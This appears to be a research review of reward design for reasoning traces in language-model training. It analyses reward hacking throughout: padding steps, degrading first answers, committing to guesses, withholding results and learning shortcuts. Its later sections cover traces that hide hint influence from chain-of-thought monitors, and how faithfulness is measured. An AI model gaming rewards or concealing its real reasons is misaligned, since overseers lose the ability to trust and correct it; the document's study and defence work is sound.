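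Direct accuracy falls when the gradient of D reaches the direct answer. Stopping the gradient there prevents only this effect. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest D still favours versions with weak direct answers. Training on traces can also change direct answers as a side effect, because the same weights produce both. Zhu and colleagues saw this side effect in thinking leakage, where training in one mode moved the boundary between the two modes.

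The clearest observed case comes from self-correction, where a model answers, looks again and answers a second time. The first answer plays the part of R0. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write a program in two attempts. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two attempts, the reward is

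(r₂ − r₁) + γ × r₁

With γ = 0, the model earns only the improvement, and training often increased it by making the first program worse. The update covered both attempts, so the gradient reached r₁. Cho and colleagues therefore chose γ = 0.5. For programs that are simply right or wrong, the rewards are:

| First attempt → second attempt | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right → right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
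| wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right → wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0, two correct programs get no more reward than two wrong ones. With γ = 0.5 they get more, but a failure followed by a success still gets the most. The remedy probably works because a small model that writes a bad first program usually can't fix it. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with 45.0% of first attempts and 54.2% of second attempts correct. A rival method that trained only the second attempt reached 46.4% and 48.6%, so the first attempts were hardly worse.

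Cho and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward, which is risky with this formula. A checkpoint that scores 45% on the first attempt and 54% on the second gets a reward of 0.54 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.315. One that scores 20% and then 50% gets 0.40, so the rule would select it even though it does worse on both attempts.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report the same exploit in their own code in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, but give no figures for it. Their model answers a question, argues against its answer and then decides again. It gets a reward of 1 for a right first answer and 1 for a right final answer, and the second reward doubles if both the first answer and the objection were wrong. Leaving aside a smaller reward for judging the objection correctly, the model gets 2 for keeping a right answer and 2 for correcting a wrong one in the doubled case, so it gains nothing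 by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. First-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% in Gemma 2 9B.

Another remedy is to limit how much the first answer changes. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which begins by rewarding only the second attempt while a penalty keeps first attempts close to the original model's. It then rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁). The sum is (1 + α) × r₂ − (α − 1) × r₁, so any α above 1 gives the first attempt's reward a negative weight if the whole sum trains both attempts. Abbasloo and Cheng used α = 10 in their version, which makes the sum 11 × r₂ − 9 × r₁. In the original experiments, first-attempt accuracy on a mathematics benchmark nevertheless rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, and it was also 60.0% without the bonus. But the penalty made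 training collapse when Cho and colleagues tried it on small models. Those models tend to repeat their first program almost unchanged, so a penalty on changing the first attempt also restricts the second.

In all these experiments, training updated the model on the first answer too, so they show what happens when the gradient reaches R0, but not whether selection or spillover causes a similar decline. Whatever the cause, the warning sign is that direct accuracy on held-out questions drops below the starting model's while accuracy with a trace stays flat. A developer can guard against this decline by keeping the gradient of D away from direct answers, giving those answers their own outcome reward, and choosing checkpoints by accuracy with a trace.

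### Committing to a guess

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 when it answers directly. Now suppose it first writes a trace that states an answer with no working, picked with the same probabilities. It then repeats this guess in its final answer almost every time, so the probability of the right answer is close to 1 if the guess was right and close to 0 (say 0.001) if it was wrong.

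| Score | Right guess (60%) | Wrong guess (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference clipped at zero | +0.4 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| Plain difference | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0.24 − 0.24 = 0 |
| Difference in log-probability | +0.51 | −6.40 | 0.31 − 2.56 = −2.25 |

A useful trace that always raises the answer probability from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 0.20 under both the clipped and plain differences, and 0.29 under the log-probability difference. It scores below the guess under the clipped difference but above it under the other two.

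The failure occurs only when the score uses graded probabilities as well as clipping. If the software instead samples answers and marks them right or wrong, the guess still scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, but the useful trace now scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

Yu and colleagues use both features in RLPR. Their filter, which drops questions whose rewards vary little, could add to the problem. If every trace for a question earns 0.20, the spread is zero and the filter is likely to drop the question. If the traces are guesses that earn either 0.4 or 0, the spread is about 0.20 and the filter is more likely to keep it. This prediction comes from the formula, not from their training runs, and it would be weaker for long reference answers with many predictable tokens.

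A developer would see answer probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 while accuracy stays at 60%. Reasoning traces would correct wrong answers about as often as they made right answers wrong. The simplest remedy is to stop clipping the score at zero.

Switching to log-probabilities also stops the guessing, but it can penalize good reasoning. Suppose a trace leads to a confident answer that is right 90% of the time, up from 60%. Its average score is 0.9 × 0.51 − 0.1 × 6.40 = −0.18, despite the large improvement. Treating every probability below 0.05 as 0.05 limits the loss on a wrong answer to 2.48. The useful trace then averages +0.21, while the guess averages −0.69.

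### Withholding the result

Rewarding a full trace for beating a shortened version of itself can favour a worse trace, as it did with traces A and B. A model can increase this reward by revealing little before the cut.

Suppose two traces do the same calculation, and both lead to the right answer 90% of the time. The first states the result halfway through and then checks it. If the software cuts this trace at the halfway point, the model is still right 88% of the time, so the score is 0.02. The second leaves every sum unfinished until the last line. If it is cut at the same point, the model is right only 60% of the time, so the score is 0.30. Even if leaving out the check lowers the second trace's final accuracy to 85%, it still scores 0.25.

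No observed case supports the prediction, but the effect could happen whenever the reward is based on cut traces and the model can vary when it writes its result. A developer can check for it by measuring accuracy on a fixed set of questions after 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace. If accuracy at the early cuts falls during training while final accuracy stays the same, the model is writing its results later in the trace. The developer can fix this by using cut traces only for testing, or by adding the correction that Tucker and colleagues describe for baselines that depend on the action.

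Rewarding the change in accuracy at every step avoids this incentive, because the total is the same wherever the rise comes. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) uses such a reward and finds that the change is zero at most steps. To give the model more to learn from, the method gives a step with no change a reduced share of the next large change. Adding empty steps before a large change could therefore increase the total reward. For example, if a decisive step raises accuracy by 0.6 and the share halves with each step back, two empty steps before it receive 0.30 and 0.15, so the three steps together receive 1.05 for a gain of 0.6.

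### Padding

When running gain counts losses as well as gains, the step credits add up to the trace's total gain, so splitting a step in two earns no extra credit. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) proves this for a reward based on how much uncertainty falls.

Clipping the losses breaks this result. Suppose the answer probability goes from 0.5 to 0.7, down to 0.4 after a confusing line, back to 0.7, and then down and up once more:

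| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | |
| Gains and losses | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gains only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The four extra steps quadruple the reward without achieving anything. Rewarding only new highs, as one method in the previous section does, prevents this.

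*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to watch for this problem in multi-turn agents. It compares the sum of the clipped rewards with the unclipped total and counts how often an agent breaks something and then repairs it. Clipping affected only 0.4% to 5.2% of turns. Compared with one-sided credit, signed credit avoided two training collapses, though the paper doesn't treat this as proof against exploitation.

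Researchers have observed padding most clearly with *process reward models*, which are neural networks trained to score each step. Like contributions, these scores add up over steps, so a model can earn more by writing more. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models could reach very high returns by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its two remedies rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps. The other does the opposite of clipping losses. It caps high scores so that most steps earn zero and poor ones lose reward, which means a model gains nothing by adding steps.

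Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using only step scores, with no check of the final answer. With two existing kinds of process reward model, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell. The responses grew long, and a measure of repeated phrases came close to its maximum.

One alternative is to estimate h, the chance that a step is the first to go wrong, and reward the step with log(1 − h). This is never above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total. Ten steps with h = 0.02 earn −0.20, and five more of the same kind bring the total to −0.30. The sum is the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right, which ties the step rewards to the outcome. A model trained with this reward solved 77.8% of MATH500, compared with 71.6% and 72.0% for the two older kinds of reward and 76.2% for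 a model trained only on checked final answers.

Models can pad critiques as well as solutions to problems. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques and was rewarded when they resembled human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

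The way software counts steps can push a model toward fewer, longer steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that subtracting an average reward from every step led a model to write its whole response as a single step. If two responses each earn 1 and the average subtracted from each step is 0.1, a one-step response keeps 0.9 and a ten-step response keeps nothing. In another run, the model produced steps that looked like thinking but didn't solve anything.

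Giving step rewards only when the final answer is right reduces the incentive to raise the score without reasoning better. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this after a run in which an agent's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The drop showed only in held-out accuracy. AdaGuard's cap on the bonus for good writing serves a similar purpose. But a model can still pad its right answers under such a rule.

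Partial credit for wrong answers also needs a limit, or a long wrong solution can outscore a short right one. *Cliff* (2026) considers rewarding the part of a wrong solution that comes before the first mistake. Suppose a right solution has 300 tokens that earn 1 each, while a wrong one has 1,000 correct tokens before its mistake that earn 0.5 each. The wrong solution then scores 500 and the right one 300. To keep the right solution ahead in this example, the wrong one must earn less than 300 / 1,000 = 0.3 per token. *Cliff* gives wrong solutions no partial credit in the main experiments, but points out that a longer correct beginning is a problem only if the added text is filler. A developer therefore has to read some of the longer traces as well as log their length.

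### Shortcuts around the intended route

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a case where a team's results improve because its members stop exchanging information. Two agents each choose from their own set of options. The options' values are visible, but one option in each set is secretly unsafe. An agent can pay to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe and then post a warning. The designer intends the agents to succeed by checking each other's options, posting warnings and choosing safely.

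In the main version of the game, the unsafe option is always the one with the highest visible value. Nobody tells the agents this, but they can infer it from many scored games. An agent that queries successfully earns 0.15 + 0.50 for right choices, minus 0.10 for the query, for a total of 0.55. An agent that already knows the pattern can skip the query, keep the full 0.65, and earn another 0.35 on a task of its own, for a total of 1.00.

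Malenfant used an optimiser that rewrites a model's prompt in response to its scores, without changing its weights. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. All three optimised prompts contained the rule to avoid the option with the highest value and take the next highest. Malenfant then kept the prompts fixed and changed the game. Success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on the values, and to 0% when it was always the one with the lowest value. With its original prompt, the model scored 89.1% and 100% in these two versions.

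A contribution reward would give some protection against shortcuts. If a model can use a pattern without writing anything, R0 rises along with R and D falls towards zero. But if it uses the pattern only after writing it down, D rewards this as though it were reasoning.

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, builds several versions of each game that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule about visible values can solve them all. The optimiser replays each version with and without the query and gives credit for the smallest gain across the versions, or zero if that gain is negative. A lucky guess in one version therefore earns nothing. However, a team can still use the intended route every time without it making much difference. With CREDIT, Muse queried and succeeded every time in all three kinds of game, but replay showed that the query beat the best alternative in only 40.9% of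 cases in the original game and 7.3% in the reversed one.

Averages can hide this failure too. Claude Opus 4.8 also reached 100% success with three optimised prompts, with an average query rate of 33.9%. It queried every time with one prompt and almost never with the other two. Only the prompt that made it query kept working when the game changed.

### What to monitor

One value of D can come from very different rates of fixing wrong answers and breaking right ones. In Abbasloo and Cheng's tests, a model answers, reads a challenge and answers again. Their published rates for Qwen3-8B give the following totals:

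| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 68.2% | 72.9% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 14.3% | 7.5% |
| Right answers broken | 19.0% | 4.7% |
| Fixed minus broken | −4.7 points | +2.8 points |

Training made the model much better at keeping right answers but worse at accepting valid corrections, and neither change can be seen from the net effect alone. The net effect of the second look improved by 7.5 points, even though the model fixed only about half as many answers as before.

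A training log should therefore contain at least these quantities, measured on the same held-out questions at every checkpoint:

- **Accuracy with a trace (R).** If the training reward rises and R doesn't, the reward has a loophole.
- **Direct accuracy (R0), for the current model and the starting model.** A fall below the starting model's level means that D overstates the progress.
- **Trace length, with the number of steps and the share of repeated phrases.** Growth without higher accuracy suggests padding, including copies of the question.
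- **Direct-answer length.** A rise suggests thinking leakage. When Gan and colleagues removed the parts of their reward that discouraged this, the hidden reasoning came back.
- **Fixed and broken answers, as separate rates.** Roughly equal rates suggest guessing. With separately sampled answers, luck alone produces some of both, so each question needs several samples.

D belongs in the log beside these figures, never in place of them, and it shouldn't decide which checkpoint to keep.

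## Testing whether the reasoning became more faithful

A training log with those figures can reveal a loophole in the reward, but it can't show whether the traces report how the model reached its answers. Testing for that means keeping three properties apart. A trace has *causal importance* if the answer changes when someone cuts or alters the trace. It is *sufficient* if an outside reader can reach the answer from the trace alone. It is *faithful* if it reports the considerations that produced the answer. Any one of them can hold without the other two:

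| What the model does | Causally important | Sufficient | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies two long numbers in a shorthand that no reader can decode, then gives the product | yes | no | no |
| Takes the answer from a hint in the question, then writes a textbook solution that leads to it | no | yes | no |
| Names the capital of France after writing "I know this from memory" | no | no | yes |

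If the model gets 5% of such products right without the shorthand and 95% with it, the shorthand has a D of 0.90. The honest remark about France has a D of zero, because the model would have answered Paris anyway. A trace can therefore have a high D without being honest or readable, or a low D on an easy question without being dishonest.

### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced a test called early answering. The experimenter stops the trace at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and counts how often that answer differs from the final one. A companion test inserts a mistake into the trace and checks whether the answer changes. Counting changed answers misses changes in the model's confidence. A model might give its answer a probability of 0.55 after the first line and 0.99 after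 the last, and early answering would register no change.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues use the probabilities instead. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives to its own final answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is

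CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where the sum runs over k from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, this answer or some other. JS is 0 when pₖ and p_T are equal. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when one of them is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose someone measures a trace at only four points:

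| | First quarter | First half | Three quarters | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| JS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0 |

The average is 0.33. If the model had already given its answer a probability of 0.94 after the first quarter, CIR would be almost zero.

CIR does not depend on whether the answer is right. Like other scores based on cut traces, it could also encourage the model to withhold its result if used as a training reward.

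Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether a trace contains enough to work out the answer without the question. Software first deletes the answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then tries to work out the answer twice, once from the question and the trace and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two attempts agree and 0 if they don't, because the question should add nothing to a complete trace. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive, since a trace can pass with some steps missing. When they repeated the scoring with GPT-4.1-mini, the results had a correlation of 0.97 with the originals.

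### How training changed both measures

Yu and colleagues used GRPO with an outcome reward to train Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that software generates and marks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the trace hardly changed the probability of the answer. In the most extreme case, a different model, Llama 3.2 3B, was trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki and wrote only "reasoning process here" as its trace, copying the words the prompt had used to illustrate the required format.

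Traces didn't reliably become more causally important as accuracy rose. Across tasks, accuracy gains had a correlation of 0.57 with changes in SR but only 0.17 with changes in CIR, and the latter was not statistically significant. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where CIR went from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42 as accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Outcome rewards can therefore produce traces that affect the answer, perhaps mainly when the model can't learn the task without such traces.

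To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct training did about as well as training with traces, averaging 5 points higher. On tasks where either measure had ended high, training with traces was ahead by 18 points. These gaps are a version of D in which R0 comes from a model trained to answer directly.

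Training Qwen on a few worked examples before reinforcement learning prevented the decline. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. They then trained Qwen to imitate these solutions, without the final answers.

| Worked examples | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
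| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. The examples may also have taught the model how to solve the puzzles, so the higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied more on the trace.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues added one of the measures to the reward, which became R + CIR or R + SR. Adding either one raised both measures and left accuracy about the same as with R alone. This reward adds dependence on the trace to correctness. It doesn't subtract a direct answer's score, so it can differ sharply from D. Suppose CIR is 0.33 when the answer depends on the trace and 0 when it doesn't:

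| Outcome | R + CIR | D |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and right without the trace | 1 | 0 |
| Right only because of the trace | 1.33 | 1 |
| Wrong only because of the trace | 0.33 | −1 |
| Wrong, and wrong without the trace | 0 | 0 |

D penalises a trace that misleads the model, while R + CIR gives that trace a higher reward than a wrong answer would earn on its own.

SR has a loophole too. If the trace copies the question, the reader has the question in both attempts, so they will usually agree even if the rest of the trace is empty. Yu and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, SR−, which also removes paraphrases of the question from the trace. Models trained with the added rewards still improved on SR−, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain. Their traces also contained more concrete steps and calculations. But neither CIR nor SR checks for considerations that the trace leaves out.

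### The argument that contribution favours honesty

A model that settles on an answer and then writes a justification gains nothing from the justification, so its D is zero. To earn a higher reward, the model has to use the trace for work it can't do otherwise, and anyone who reads the trace can see that work. If this is right, rewarding contribution should make traces more faithful without measuring faithfulness.

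*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, an online proposal, uses a separate reviewer model to read each trace and mark the steps that helped to solve the problem. Training then rewards only the marked steps, or uses an edited trace without the useless ones. The reviewer sees the text but not the network's internal state, so it can identify the useful steps only if the trace is faithful. *Deliberative Credit Assignment* argues that a model would learn more from its faithful traces, and that faithful reasoning would become more common during training. It also argues that the model can't gain by fooling the reviewer, because the total reward depends only on whether the answer is right and the reviewer only decides how to distribute it.

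The author has planned experiments but reports no results, and the argument has weak points. A trace's total reward stays fixed only if training divides it among the marked tokens. If every marked token received the full reward, a trace with 80 marked tokens would get twice the total of one with 40, so training would favor traces that look useful. Even with a fixed total, an honest trace and a polished after-the-fact justification get the same reward when both end in the right answer. The reviewer may mark plausible steps in the justification, and training would then reinforce them. Poorly assigned credit may slow learning, but that alone doesn't make the justification less likely next time. The author accepts that justifying an answer afterwards may be more efficient on some problems, but expects faithful reasoning to do better on complex ones.

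The main objection to any argument of this kind is that an answer can depend on a trace that conceals something. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A question asks for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, which is 0.234375, but metadata in the prompt gives the answer as 0.24609375. One model writes the correct calculation, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, and then gives the product as 0.24609375 without mentioning the metadata. The model may well copy its final answer from that line, in which case the trace is causally important. A reader can also find the answer in the trace, but can't tell from it where the number came from.

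A stricter definition doesn't fully solve this. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) require a faithful trace to be sufficient, necessary (by which they mean causally important) and complete. A trace is complete if a reader who has it would learn nothing more about the answer from the question. Requiring completeness catches a hint that changes the answer without affecting the trace. But the coin-flip trace could meet all three conditions, because the false product puts the hinted number in the trace without revealing its source.

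Jia and colleagues also found that a model can acknowledge hints more often than another while appearing to depend less on its reasoning trace. They took science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer, and had four other models judge whether the trace acknowledged the hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But when they blocked access to the trace and measured how much the answer probabilities changed, Qwen3-8B appeared to depend on its trace less than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did. A gradient-based measure reversed this ranking, so the result depends on the measure used.

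A small calculation shows what D can and can't do here. Suppose a hint is right 75% of the time and the model follows it when it answers directly:

| What the model writes | Accuracy | D |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that it is following the hint | 75% | 0 |
| Invents a calculation that ends in the hinted answer | 75% | 0 |
| Works out the answer properly | 95% | 0.20 |

D gives proper working a higher reward than the shortcut, but R alone would do so by just as much. Neither reward distinguishes the admission from the invention, because both depend only on how often the answers are right.

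This limitation matters for oversight because a monitor can catch a model exploiting a faulty test only if the trace reveals the exploit. Korbak and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that because reasoning models think in human language, developers can read their traces for signs that the models intend to misbehave. They call this monitoring imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their training decisions affect it. A model that depends more on its trace may be less able to carry out complicated misbehaviour without writing it down, but it still might not write down its real reason.

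### Faithfulness after training for dependence

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model on R − R0, with a direct answer as the counterfactual, and then tested whether its traces became more faithful. Two related experiments from 2026 give mixed results.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. A correct decision earned 1, plus a bonus of 0.3 if the model would have decided differently after only part of its trace. With only two possible decisions, the bonus applies exactly when the shortened trace leads to the wrong one. If R0 is the outcome after the shortened trace, the reward is therefore

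R + 0.3 × max(0, R − R0)

The reward is an outcome reward plus a clipped contribution, but the contribution is measured against a cut trace rather than a direct answer. The bonus didn't measurably improve faithfulness. The model's dependence on its own trace, which the bonus was meant to increase, didn't grow either.

Mendi and Bent suggest that the bonus rewarded the wrong kind of dependence. Without any reasoning, the untrained model chose to speak almost every time. Cutting part of its trace pushed it towards speaking, and replacing that part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions. Much of the apparent dependence therefore came from disturbing the format, not from losing the trace's content. They also repeated training with different random seeds. Runs with the same reward differed from each other more than the two rewards did, so a single run of each could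 easily have shown a false effect.

Yu, Chen and colleagues tested several dependence rewards on Gemma 3 4B. Their own, also called CRoS, shuffles the lines of a trace and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

F = ℓ(original trace) − average ℓ(shuffled traces)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to the model's answer. Among the correct responses to a question, training raises the reward by up to 0.3 for those with the highest F and lowers it by up to 0.3 for those with the lowest. CRoS compares a trace with a damaged version of itself. The researchers left out rewards that compare the trace with filler, partly because that counterfactual doesn't depend on what the trace contained, so GRPO's comparison within the group would mostly reflect the final answers.

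The faithfulness test used questions from 27 datasets, limited to those the model answered correctly without help. The researchers added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, kept the cases where the model switched to that answer, and had another model judge whether the trace acknowledged the hint. They also measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with hints, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training reward | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy |
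|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| R | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| R + early answering | 4.8% | 0.154 |
| R + CIR | 10.7% | 0.191 |
| R + inserted mistakes | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| R + SR | 13.3% | 0.106 |
| R + CRoS | 34.0% | 0.218 |

Four of the five added rewards made the traces less open about hints than R alone did. The two based on cutting the trace did worst, and they also shortened the average trace from 1,890 tokens with R alone to 350 with early answering and 316 with CIR. Only 27% and 30% of these short traces, respectively, explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% under CRoS. Yu, Chen and colleagues think the models had learned to write so little useful reasoning that the final answer was partly a guess, which made it likely to change wherever the trace was cut.

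This conflicts with the earlier finding that adding CIR to the reward produced more concrete steps. The two experiments used different models and puzzles, and Yu, Chen and colleagues gave the bonus only to correct answers. They also used a weight of 0.3 for CRoS and 1.0 for the methods it was compared with, so the larger weight may explain part of the difference between the methods.

CRoS raised disclosure on all four types of hint, and a stricter check that looked for explicit mentions of the hint's source put disclosure at 26.0%, compared with 13.3% for R alone. But the model also followed more hints. If the sycophancy score is the share of questions on which a hint changed the answer, the model followed a hint without saying so on about 8% of questions before training (0.106 × 0.798), 11% with R alone, and 14% with CRoS (0.218 × 0.660). A monitor would then catch a larger fraction of the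 hints that changed the answer but miss more of them in total.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes *CoSR*, a method that drops a random reasoning step, then rewards the model if the answer changes and reduces its reward if the answer stays the same. This rule would also penalise the model for a useful second check, or for faithful reasoning on an easy question.

### Testing coherence and disclosure directly

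Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, test whether a trace and its answer remain coherent when someone interferes with the trace. Their benchmark has 7,186 items from seven kinds of task, including mathematics, code and legal questions. The model first responds normally. It then responds again after the researchers plant a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of its trace. To pass, the model has to meet two conditions:

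- In both responses, the trace and the answer support the same conclusion, or the model explicitly explains why it changed course.
- The planted argument changes the conclusion of the later reasoning or the final answer.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the responses failed. Most failures were breaks in coherence, such as when a model dropped the planted argument without saying so and answered as before. The pass rate was lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%). Accuracy predicted faithfulness only weakly once the researchers controlled for differences between models and tasks.

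The benchmark was also used to test outcome-based training. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the pass rate from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Applying it directly to the base version of MiMo made almost no difference (59.3% to 58.7%). Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always lower the pass rate much, but two model families are too few to explain when it does. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work with a different kind of test, which checks whether the reasoning acknowledges cues. In that work, faithfulness rose at first under outcome rewards and then levelled off.

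The 49.7% depends on how RFEval defines a pass. A model can pass by following the planted mistake to a wrong answer. As the conditions are written, a model that openly points out the mistake and returns to its original answer fails, because its conclusion hasn't changed. RFEval therefore measures whether the reasoning steers the answer coherently, and a coherent trace can still omit a hint.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model directly for disclosing what influenced its answer. Their method, CST, starts with a question containing a cue, such as the user's opinion about the answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the response and predicts what the first model would have answered without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. This encourages the model to state when a cue changed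 its answer and not to attribute its answer to a cue that had no effect.

CST makes its own comparison, weighting examples by whether the simulator predicts better with the trace than from the answer alone. This measures what the trace adds to the reader's understanding of the model rather than to the model's accuracy. CST can therefore reward an honest trace on an easy question, but it gives no reward for an unreadable trace, even one that leads to the right answer.

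When a trace fails the test, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, and training then uses the rewritten version. On a set of logic questions, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts combine both kinds of error into one score, the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of unaffected answers that the simulator correctly identifies. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. Accuracy usually changed by only 1 to 2 points.

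Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning with the same test. It scored 78% after two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to do so. On types of cue the model had not seen in training, rewriting scored 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%.

The score improved much less for cues that argue against an answer (from 53% to 57%) than for cues that favour one (from 34% to 72%). When the changed questions were ordinary variations instead of cues, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and training on one kind of change didn't carry over to the other. A model trained with CST can also still follow the cue. In one example, it writes that it will adjust its response to match the user's view, and then does so.

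A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and alter the update. Jia and colleagues, for example, stop the answer from attending directly to the question when they compute the update, so the model learns to carry information through the trace. They report that this and similar changes made shortcuts and reward exploitation more visible in the traces. *CASE* (2026) likewise strengthens the path from trace to answer and weakens the direct path from the question. These methods make the trace harder to bypass, but the coin-flip example shows that a model can still carry a hint through the trace without identifying it.

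### A test protocol

The comparison needs the starting model and two versions trained with the same data and about the same compute, one rewarded with R alone and the other with the contribution reward. Each trained version needs at least three training runs. R0 must also affect the update under the contribution reward, for example through clipping, or both versions will receive the same training.

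Nobody should use the test questions for training or for choosing checkpoints. The developer should sort them by the starting model's accuracy and keep the groups fixed:

- **Hard questions**, on which direct accuracy is below about 30% and a trace helps a lot. Causal importance matters most here.
- **Easy questions**, on which direct accuracy is above about 90%. A low D is fine here, but a dishonest trace isn't.
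- **Questions with a misleading hint**, drawn from those the model answers correctly without one. The hints should be of types that training didn't use, and some should argue against the right answer.
- **Altered questions**, with changed numbers or conditions, for testing whether a reader of the original trace can predict the model's new answer.

The developer takes the same measures on all three versions:

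| Measure | How to take it | What would support greater faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | With a trace and with a fixed-format direct answer | Neither falls |
| Causal importance | Answer probability after cuts at several points, compared with filler in place of the missing text | Rises on hard questions, beyond the effect of filler |
| Sufficiency | SR−, with the answer and copies of the question removed | Rises or holds steady |
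| Disclosure | Share of hint-driven answers whose traces acknowledge the hint | Rises on every type of hint |
| Silent influence | Share of *all* hinted questions on which the model follows the hint without saying so | Falls |
| False admissions | Share of unaffected answers whose traces blame the hint | Doesn't rise |
| Prediction | A reader's accuracy on altered questions, with and without the original trace | The gain from the trace grows |

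The prediction test needs a ceiling, meaning the highest accuracy a reader could achieve, because a model's answers vary from sample to sample. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) estimates this ceiling by sampling the model's answer repeatedly and always predicting the most common one. If a reader predicts the answer correctly 60% of the time without the trace and 70% with it, and the ceiling is 90%, the trace provides a third of the possible improvement.

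The same variation affects the hint test. An answer can change between two samples by chance, so each question needs several samples with the hint and several without. The test also needs many questions, because most hints have no effect. If a hint changes 15% of answers, 2,000 questions yield about 300 usable cases. With a disclosure rate near 20%, the difference between two models then has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, before counting variation between training runs. A test of this size could distinguish a 10-point rise from noise, but not a 3-point rise.

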